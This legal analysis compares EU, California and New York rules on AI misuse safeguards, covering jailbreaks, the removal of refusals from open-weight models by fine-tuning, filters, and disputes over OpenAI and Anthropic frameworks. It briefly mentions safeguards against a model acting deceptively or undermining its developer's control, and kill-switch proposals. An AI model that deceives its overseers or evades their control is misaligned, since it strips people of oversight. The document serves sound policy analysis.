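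For misuse safeguards, the final commitment is weaker on paper than the draft's because it no longer expressly requires the state of the art or expects developers to reduce a risk further once it is acceptable. The final text is firmer on the decision to proceed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already complained that the third draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted" from the first, referring to the Code's protections in general, including the range of risks and the treatment of whistleblowers. It also objected that the Code drew largely on companies' existing practices.

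The drafters do not appear to have explained why misuse safeguards got no list of their own, but the general principles in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggest possible reasons. The drafters wanted a text that could keep up with fast-changing technology, and they described finding the most effective safety methods as an evolving challenge. They also wrote that commitments may need adapting for developers who release model parameters freely, because those developers have different tools.

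These principles applied to the whole Code, so they can't fully explain why it treated security differently. The more likely explanation is that security is a more mature field. Companies in many industries have used encryption and multi-factor authentication for years, and these work in much the same way for any model. Misuse safeguards are newer, and which ones work depends on the risk. For example, a filter that recognises instructions for growing a pathogen does nothing against personalised political persuasion. A compulsory output filter would also, in practice, have ruled out open-weight releases.

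Politics may also have played a part. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) described a "challenging political situation" for the Code, since the Commission had published a plan in April 2025 to cut red tape and make Europe a leader in AI. This is evidence of general pressure towards lighter rules, but it doesn't show that anyone removed a particular safeguard requirement.

Still, the drafters could have used the format of Appendix 4 for misuse, pairing an objective, such as stopping universal jailbreaks, with a named measure, such as an output filter. Developers of open-weight models would then have had to propose an equivalent measure. As it is, a signatory must explain how its chosen safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1, but it need not explain why it left out any particular one.

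### Whether an open-weight model can comply

These duties still apply to developers who release their models under an open licence. The Act's exemptions for open-source models concern documentation and do not extend to models with systemic risk (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

Measure 5.1 expressly mentions fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning can undo refusals, and filters and account monitoring do not cover downloaded copies, so at first sight it seems that no open-weight model could meet the measure.

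The instruction to take the release strategy into account makes this less clear, because it can be read in two opposite ways. On a lenient reading, the AI Office should expect less of a developer that publishes its model's parameters, because that developer can't use filters or account bans. The drafters' remark about adapting commitments to freely released models supports this reading. On a strict reading, the developer has to choose safeguards that still work once the parameters are public, and if none exist, it should release the model another way.

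The strict reading fits the final text better. The Code lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk. One of its examples of staged access is initially withholding the parameters from public download. The remark about adapting commitments appears in the March draft but not in the final chapter's recitals.

This does not amount to a ban on open-weight models with systemic risk. Whether one is allowed depends on how dangerous it would be with its safeguards removed.

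A developer can comply without robust refusals if its model would be harmless enough with the refusals removed. Suppose its framework calls for misuse safeguards only from tier two, and the model stays in tier one after skilled testers have removed its refusals and fine-tuned it on relevant material. An attacker who removed the refusals would gain little, so robust refusals are not "necessary" in the glossary's sense. The developer would have to test a modified version, because the Code requires it to draw out the abilities that a misuser could reach.

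If the modified model reaches tier two, the developer needs a safeguard that survives modification. Data filtering is the most promising method on the Code's list, but users can put the missing knowledge back, and the public evidence doesn't yet show that any method reliably stops a determined person who has the parameters. The estimate that ten attempts break safeguards in half of cases covers attacks in general and doesn't measure how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, which gives the attacker more control than a jailbreak does.

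A developer in this position probably can't satisfy Measure 5.1 while publishing the parameters. It could offer the model through its own servers, with filters and account monitoring, and reconsider publishing later. A developer can't recall downloaded copies, so the safety margin for an open-weight model has to cover every improvement in fine-tuning methods for as long as people use those copies.

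The Code gives little support to developers who object that withholding one model achieves little when a comparable one will soon be available anyway. The objection has some force as a policy argument, since the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the industry's leaders in November 2025. But Commitment 6 exempts a model from its security rules if the model is less capable than one that people can already download, and Commitment 5 has no such exemption, which suggests the drafters left it out deliberately. The AI Office's restrictions on marginal-risk clauses support the same reading.

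The problem is likely to grow as open-weight models improve. According to the International AI Safety Report, several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models have stayed less than a year behind, some of them should now be reaching similar abilities. Their developers can't apply the same protections to models that people download.

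### Developers that have not signed

On 1 August 2026, the European Commission's website listed 21 full signatories to the Code of Practice. The list did not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three are known for open-weight models, though Mistral AI, another well-known publisher of such models, has signed. Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). The Commission warns that new signatures may not appear on the list immediately.

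Article 55(1) also binds developers that have not signed the Code, if they have placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that proving compliance by other means may be more burdensome and time-consuming.

A developer that has not signed the Code would need to show which misuse risks it looked for, how it tested the model, which safeguards it chose and why they reduce the risk enough. It can do this without risk tiers, and it has not promised to stop if its own assessment finds the risk too high. But the Code still informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose, as GovAI notes. In the gap analysis the Commission has suggested, the developer would also go through Measure 5.1 and explain any difference from it.

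A non-signatory could argue for a different standard, for example that Article 55(1) requires it to mitigate a risk but not to reduce it to a level fixed in advance, or that the benefits of an open release should be weighed against its risks. The Act's short wording leaves room for both arguments, and no court has considered either.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand that a developer provide documents and any further information needed to show compliance with Article 55, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of the requests it sent in late August 2026 covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies. Receiving a request does not mean the Commission has found wrongdoing.

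### Whether the EU texts set a result

For misuse safeguards, the Code mostly requires signatories to follow a process: they must identify the risk, analyse it, decide whether it is acceptable, mitigate it and repeat. Under the framework, each signatory must also write its own criteria and implement them. Appendix 4 prescribes specific measures, but only for security, and signatories must disclose information through reports to the AI Office. It is debatable whether the texts also require safeguards to achieve particular outcomes.

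The argument that safeguards must work in practice starts with Measures 4.2 and 5.1 of the Code. Commitment 5 requires safeguards that "ensure" acceptable risk, and Measure 5.1 requires the safeguards themselves to be robust, however much effort the developer made. A signatory that carried out every assessment with care but ended up with an easily bypassed filter would satisfy a rule that covered only process, but it would breach Measure 5.1, at least if the model could do serious harm without the filter. The developer's own view of acceptability is not final either, since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could still find that the developer had not mitigated the risk as Article 55(1) requires.

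The opposing argument is that a test result means little if the company bound by the threshold also chooses it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One accepts the risk if skilled testers find no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, and the other if they find none in 50. Each can call its criterion appropriate and write a justification, and the Code gives no figure to settle which is right. Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, arguing that the AI Office is enforcing definitions over which it has little power, and that nobody compels developers to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing.

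That last claim is somewhat overstated for signatories. The Code requires them to record key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and to give that record to the AI Office on request. Her broader point still holds, because a record of a choice doesn't show whether the choice was good enough.

Unlike Article 55(1), the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent names the harmful output. According to William Fry, the recitals call for measures that demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. "Sufficiently" is vague here too, but an inspector can enter a prompt and see whether such an image appears, whereas no inspector can directly observe whether a model has raised the probability of a biological attack.

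Leaving the level open can reasonably be defended. A legislator who had set a number in 2024 or 2025 would have had little evidence for it. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the experts as saying it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. A fixed figure might have been too lax for the next generation of models or impossible for any developer to meet.

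On balance, the EU texts are best read as a process rule that lets the developer choose the result, backed by an outcome rule for clear failures. A signatory that ignores its own criteria, or whose safeguards plainly don't work against the attackers in its own scenarios, would struggle to defend itself under either rule. A signatory that sets lenient criteria and applies them consistently would be harder to challenge, because the AI Office would have to argue that the criteria themselves are not appropriate, and it has so far published no benchmark for misuse safeguards to compare them with.

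## What California and New York require of safeguards

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own written framework, and New York's RAISE Act copies most of that duty almost word for word. Neither state sets a condition like the one in the EU's Code, which lets a signatory release a model only if it has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### The framework duty in SB 53

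Under section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, and four of them bear directly on misuse safeguards:

- defining and assessing the thresholds that show whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
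- applying mitigations, based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations

The other six concern industry standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased parameters, critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

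This sequence of thresholds, tests, safeguards and a review before release resembles the Code's. Unlike the Code, however, SB 53 does not require measurable thresholds, a safety margin or safeguards that withstand attack. It also does not require a developer to hold a model back if the review finds its safeguards inadequate, although the developer must describe how it reviews their adequacy.

The item on third parties works the same way. A developer could write that it hires outside testers only for risks its own staff cannot assess, and would comply by doing so.

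Publishing the framework is a disclosure duty, but the words "implement" and "comply with" also bind the company to follow what it published. For example, a company would fail to implement its framework if it never hired anyone to run the tests, and would fail to comply with it if it skipped the tests for one model to sell that model sooner.

### Whether any safeguard is compulsory

SB 53 does not mention filters, refusal training, account monitoring or any other misuse safeguard, so a developer must use a particular safeguard only if its own framework provides for it. Whether a developer must have at least one safeguard is less clear.

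On one reading, California's act does not itself require a developer to have adequate safeguards, or any at all. It requires a description of the developer's approach, and "we rely on our terms of use" describes one. The penalty clause supports this reading. It covers four failures: not publishing or transmitting a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. Having poor safeguards, or none, is not on the list. The act's findings also state an intent to create more transparency, then add that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The legislature would probably have worded this differently if it believed the act made due care compulsory.

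The other reading starts from the definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no means of mitigating anything does not fit that definition, so a company that published one would have failed to publish a "compliant document", the first failure on the penalty list. The item on mitigations also refers to "applying" them, which presupposes that the developer has some. Under the clause on liberal construction, courts must resolve doubts in favour of the act's purposes.

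The second reading seems better for a framework that offers no mitigations, because the first is hard to reconcile with the definition. But the second reading requires very little of developers. They choose the thresholds, so a developer that sets them high enough may never have to apply a mitigation. A developer whose model does cross the threshold could satisfy the act with a single safeguard of its own choice, however weak. No court appears to have ruled on either reading.

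The item on standards could make the duty more demanding over time. If a standards body agreed that models past a certain capability need output filters, every large developer would have to describe how it approaches incorporating that standard. A developer could still consider the standard and choose another method, but it would have to say so publicly.

It is also unclear how much detail a framework must include. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists this among the choices that California makes as it begins to implement the act. The level of detail affects how much of the act anyone can enforce, because a vague commitment is almost impossible to violate.

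### The rules on false statements and changes

Two further provisions keep a developer from publishing one thing and doing another.

The first is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any frontier developer, large or small, says about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The ban applies outside official documents too, so a developer could break it in a blog post, a sales presentation or an interview with its chief executive.

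The exception protects a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces, based on a careful test, that its filter stops nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, and a researcher later finds a hole that the test missed. The exception would probably protect the company's mistaken statement. If the company's own testers had reported the hole a week before the announcement, the statement would not be reasonable, even if the executive who made it sincerely believed it.

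The exception applies only to statements. SB 53 has no matching defence for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, even by honest mistake. A court could still take the mistake into account when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The second provision requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. The developer may amend the framework at any time, but if the amendment is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the justification, so "Our competitors do not do this" would be enough if it was the real reason. A false reason would violate the ban on false statements about how the company manages risk.

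SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish an amended framework but does not settle whether they may act on the change before publishing it. A company could decide on 1 March to drop a promised filter, release its model without the filter on 2 March and publish the amended framework on 30 March, within the deadline. The Attorney General could reply that the company still had to follow the old framework on 2 March, because it was the only one published, and that leaving it online for four weeks misled everybody who read it. A cautious company would publish the amended framework before releasing the model.

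### Three invented developers

To see how these provisions work together, suppose three large frontier developers, Lowell, Marsh and Quill, each have a new model that crosses the company's own threshold for biological weapons.

In its framework, Lowell promises only to train any such model to refuse dangerous requests and to review the refusals before release, and it does both. Within a day of the release, hobbyists publish a jailbreak that gets past the refusals. Lowell has not broken SB 53, because it did what it promised and the act does not require any particular level of robustness. It would face legal trouble if it had told the public that its refusals reliably stop misuse while its own tests showed otherwise.

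Marsh promises strong input and output filters on all biology requests. Shortly before release, its engineers find that the filters slow the service down, so Marsh ships the model without them. Marsh has failed to comply with its own framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. This is a violation even though nobody has come to harm and Marsh's model, which also refuses dangerous requests, is no easier to misuse than Lowell's. If Marsh's release documents describe the filters as active, that is probably a second violation. If a technician had switched the filters off by accident, the good-faith exception might cover the description, but Marsh would still have failed to comply with its framework.

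Quill makes the same promise as Marsh, and its filters also make the product too slow. It removes the filters from its framework, publishes the new version with that explanation, and then releases the model. This complies with SB 53. Quill would have violated the act if it had released the model before changing the framework, taken more than 30 days to publish the change, or given a false reason for it.

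Only Marsh clearly breaks the law, although all three models rely on refusals alone after release. Lawyers advising a fourth company would therefore recommend vague promises. This incentive to be vague is the main objection to a rule that holds companies to their own promises, and SB 53 has no direct remedy for it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi defends SB 53 on the grounds that acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave the public exposed, so a state should first collect evidence from the companies that have it. On this view, Quill's published explanation is useful in itself, because it shows legislators that a safeguard they might have required reduces speed. But the argument works only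 if companies write frameworks specific enough to learn from.

Other rules also limit how weak a developer's promised safeguards can be. Most large American developers have signed the EU's Code, which requires them to set out safeguards for each risk tier, although they may use a different document in California. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place. Somebody injured by a weapon that Lowell's model helped build could still bring an ordinary lawsuit arguing that the model's safeguards were careless, and Lowell could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed its framework.

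### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute much like Marsh's arose about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which contains its risk thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required for a model at that level. Fortune reported that month that these safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively or undermining its developer's control. They are therefore not strictly misuse safeguards, but SB 53 treats a broken promise about either kind the same way.

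OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods). It said its tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue under the act's penalty clause, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders can infer little from this, because SB 53 contains no procedure for answering a complaint that a developer has broken its framework.

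The Midas Project relied on the framework's wording, while OpenAI relied on what it had meant by that wording. SB 53 does not specify which should prevail. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because the developer chose the words and nobody else had a chance to clarify them. The instruction to construe the act liberally also favours the stricter reading. However, a court would be reluctant to penalise a company for departing from a sentence that reasonable people understood in two ways.

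OpenAI explained its interpretation of the framework in the system card, the report it published with the model. This is good evidence that any claim to have complied was made in good faith, which would help OpenAI against a charge of falsely claiming compliance. The good-faith exception would not help against a charge of failing to follow the framework if a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards.

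Like Quill, OpenAI could have amended its framework before release and published its reasons. If the amendment had mentioned long-range autonomy, there would have been little left to complain about. The act lets developers amend their frameworks, but the case raises the question of whether they can get the same result by reinterpreting them after release. If they can, the 30-day rule loses much of its point, because any company with a loosely worded framework could defend an omission by how it interprets the wording.

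### Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic's policy change in the same month resembles Quill's case. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, had included a pledge to pause development of more capable models if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the public safer.

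If the policy was Anthropic's framework for the purposes of SB 53, the act required Anthropic only to publish the revised text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published the two together. The act does not require a replacement to be as strict as the original, and no official has to approve it.

However, it is doubtful that the 30-day rule applied. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If this separation is legally valid, a company can keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and abandon them without giving notice.

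SB 53 seems to let a developer designate which document is its framework, because the act refers to "a" framework that the developer must write and publish. A court that decided otherwise would also discourage companies from promising anything beyond the legal minimum. The argument against this reading is that the act defines a framework by its contents, whatever its title, and a policy on thresholds and safeguards for severe risks fits that definition rather well.

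The ban on false statements applies to both documents. If a company privately gave up a pledge to pause but left it in either document on its website to reassure the public, it would be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

European law is stricter: as a signatory to the Code, Anthropic can cite a competitor's progress to justify a risk only in exceptional circumstances.

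### What New York copies and what it changes

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further than California's law, SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature replaced it with Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, which is modelled on SB 53 and set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill 8828.

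Section 1421, which contains the duties on safeguards, lists the same ten matters as SB 53 in the same order and repeats the false-statement ban, the good-faith exception and the 30-day rule. Lowell, Marsh and Quill would fare the same in New York as in California, except that penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten |
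| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue over a broken framework | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| General power to make rules | None | The new office may adopt rules to implement the act |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Cost of supervision | No charge to developers under the act | Large developers share the cost |

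The small change in wording in the first row could affect safeguards. A company can describe how it "approaches" mitigation using general principles, but describing "in detail" how it "handles" mitigation suggests an account of actual practice, including which safeguards it applies and when. New York's Attorney General could plausibly argue that a framework promising "appropriate measures" does not comply. Large developers have little reason to publish a vaguer framework for California than for New York, so New York's wording may in practice set the level of detail for both states. Any detailed promise would then be enforceable in both.

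Section 1424 of the RAISE Act provides that the act's obligations add to those in other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. SB 53 has a similar provision. Section 1424 creates no duty concerning safeguards. Victims of misuse cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but they keep any claims they already had.

New York's new office is the largest difference between the two states. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

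A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with this office and has paid its share of the costs. These are the only conditions in either state's law that a developer must meet before it may operate a model, and neither concerns safety. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons, so a company with no working safeguards could still file a complete one.

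Under the New York act, the office receives and reviews incident reports, collects summaries of some risk assessments, publishes the list of registered developers and writes an annual report. Hochul's announcement of the law described a broader role, saying the office "will assess large frontier developers" (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*). No clause expressly allows the office to test a model or inspect a safeguard. Developers do not have to send it their frameworks, although it may make a rule requiring them to.

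The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. A critical review from the centre would not make a weak framework unlawful, but it could show the Attorney General where a company's promises are too vague to count as detailed.

### Whether New York could add safeguards by rule

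Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" to facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

Under a broad reading, the first sentence would be sufficient. The office might claim that the act's requirement for developers to describe how they apply mitigations needs a minimum set of mitigations to work. The Department of Financial Services has written rules of this kind before. Its cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers requires specific measures such as multi-factor authentication.

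The narrow reading is more convincing. A rule that implements the act must carry out a duty already in it, and the act contains no duty to use a filter or to resist a given number of jailbreaks. The second sentence grants a power to add requirements but mentions only reporting and publication, which would be odd if the first sentence already allowed new safeguards. New York's highest court also has a record of striking down rules in which an agency made policy on its own. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it annulled a ban on smoking in many indoor public places because the state's health council had made a choice that belonged to the legislature. A rule requiring output filters would invite the same challenge, particularly because the governor and legislature had just replaced a stricter version of the act.

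The office could still influence safeguards without prescribing them. It could define "in detail" so that a framework must name the safeguards that apply at each threshold, state how the developer tested them and explain what happens when a test fails. Such a rule would be about description, which is what section 1421 requires. The governor's signing memo gives this approach some support, since it refers to frameworks "with standardized criteria", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lowell could comply by writing that it uses only refusal training, but customers and journalists could then compare its framework with its competitors' frameworks, which would follow the same format. A developer would also be bound to use any safeguard it named.

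The office does not appear to have proposed any rule on safeguards by late November 2026, but it has issued guidance on filing. Large developers operating in New York are to register by 1 January 2027 and submit their summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

In September 2026 Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down a model, Spangler reports. A bill in Congress from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down the systems it covers. On the narrow reading of section 1429, New York's office could require developers to publish whether they have a kill switch, but only the legislature could require them to build one. The office may recommend such a change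 to the act in its annual reports, which are due from January 2028.

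## Laws and bills that demand a result

Lowell, the invented developer whose refusals failed within a day, complies with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act because neither act requires safeguards that work. Both legislatures had earlier passed bills with that requirement, but California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor signed the other only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The EU now has a rule in force that demands a result, but it covers intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not weapons or cyberattacks.

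### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Like SB 53, it required developers to write, publish and follow a safety document. Section 22603 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also contained two requirements that SB 53 lacks.

The first, a duty of care, required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm before releasing a model or using it for anything except training, testing or legal compliance. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The second barred a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable such harm.

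A developer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. If it hires excellent testers and installs every filter it can find, but a tester still gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer has probably taken reasonable care. It might still have to withhold the model, because the ban had no exception for companies that did their best. Its only argument would be that the risk was not "unreasonable", a word that lets a court weigh the risk against the model's benefits.

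The bill gave courts four factors for judging reasonable care:

- the quality of the developer's safety document
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than those of companies with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk

No factor was conclusive. The comparison with other companies would have hurt Lowell, which used only refusal training, if its competitors also ran filters.

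SB 1047 also addressed vague promises by calling for a developer's document to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The developer also had to record its tests so that others could repeat them.

The bill was less clear about open-weight models. It extended the duties to "derivatives" of a model, including copies that other people had modified. But the literal text covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that. This gap looks like a drafting mistake. A developer would still have had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards.

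The commentator Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, read the safeguard provisions as mostly a requirement to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is true of most of the bill's text, but the bar on release would have applied even to a company that followed its policy perfectly.

Only the Attorney General could sue over safeguards. He could seek an injunction for any violation, but a civil penalty only if the violation had caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. For later violations, the maximum was 30 percent.

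In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that methods for preventing catastrophic harm were changing fast. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

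In his veto message, Newsom did not argue that "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" is too vague to apply. His main complaint was the bill's focus on the largest models, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which kept that focus and the same threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the duty to achieve a result. The veto is therefore weak evidence that such a duty would have been unworkable.

### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

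New York's legislature passed its bill on 12 June 2025. Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. A separate subdivision barred deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

The wording was stricter than California's in one respect. The safeguard duty did not mention reasonable care, so a developer whose safeguards were not appropriate couldn't defend itself by showing how hard it had tried. The bill also addressed part of Newsom's complaint about smaller models by covering models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

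Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. When another person caused the harm, as in nearly every case of misuse, it was attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

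The last condition resembles a test in American product liability law, where an injured person often has to show that the manufacturer could have used a safer design. It would have protected a developer from blame for attacks that no available safeguard could have stopped. The "probable consequence" condition could have been harder for the Attorney General to meet. Almost none of a chatbot's millions of users will try to build a weapon, so a developer could have argued that an attack was possible but never probable. If a court had accepted this, the rule on weapons misuse would have had little effect.

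The Attorney General could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not make penalties depend on harm or an imminent threat.

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued that the danger was close. Their press release, on the New York State Senate's website, cited scams run with American models, as well as OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. This is a good argument for some duty, since a company that publishes such a warning can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. It is a weaker argument that "appropriate" is a clear enough standard.

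Governor Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She had opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). Berman and Oberfield (2025) report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that technology companies lobbied hard and that Hochul pushed the penalties down.

Her criticism of the wording was fair, because the bill did not define "appropriate" and gave courts no list of factors like the one in SB 1047. The legislature could have fixed this by adding such a list or letting an agency define the term. Instead, the amending bill that the New York State Senate has published repealed the article and replaced it without the safeguard duty or the bar on deployment. It also dropped the duty to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million,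 and removed the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions under the act.

Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, about 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March. New York may therefore have had an outcome rule for misuse safeguards in effect for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a 2025 online commentary, described the bill as "centrally a transparency bill" even before the amendment. Most of the bill's clauses did concern transparency, but only the few others would have let New York challenge a developer whose promises were inadequate, even if it kept them all.

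### The EU ban on intimate images and abuse material

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

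A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for either purpose. Safeguards are no defence in that case. For systems with other purposes, such as a general image generator, Article 5(1a) sets out a test in several steps. An enforcer would have to ask:

- whether the system's design, training, capabilities or user features make the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"
- whether a user can get that output without significant technical modification
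- whether the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output, even when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways
- whether the provider can correct misuse that it observes or that others report

The last two steps belong together, because a provider needs safeguards that do both.

The word "reproducible" protects a provider from a single freak result. The provider has a good defense if an inspector tries 500 prompts and gets one prohibited image that nobody can produce again, but not if a simple instruction works one time in five. The regulation doesn't set a threshold between these rates.

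Recital 12 suggests data cleaning, refusal training, output filtering, abuse detection, safe prompt design, guardrails that act on prompts while the system runs, usage restrictions, and notice and action mechanisms, through which people report material and the provider responds. Under the recital, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and either prevent prohibited output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The Code of Practice is looser on this point because its recitals call for the state of the art only "often".

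AlgorithmWatch (2026), an advocacy group that supported the ban, wanted systems to be required to ask for consent whenever they depict a real person. The final text does not require this, and its recital calls for a means of collecting and proving consent only where a system is intended to make intimate material.

Open-weight image models get some allowance when someone gets around the safeguards. The corrective measures need only be reasonable for that system, given how the provider released it, and the recital gives open-source release as an example. The initial safeguards get no similar allowance beyond the general rule that they be reasonable for the specific system, so a provider has to build in what protection it can before it publishes the parameters, for instance by cleaning the training data. It is unclear whether a small add-on that a user can download and install in minutes counts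 as "significant technical modification". If it does, the provider isn't responsible for what the modified model produces.

Anyone testing whether a system complies with the second prohibition risks producing illegal material. Recital 13 lists legitimate testing of this kind among the activities that a "without right" defence can cover, if national law provides one.

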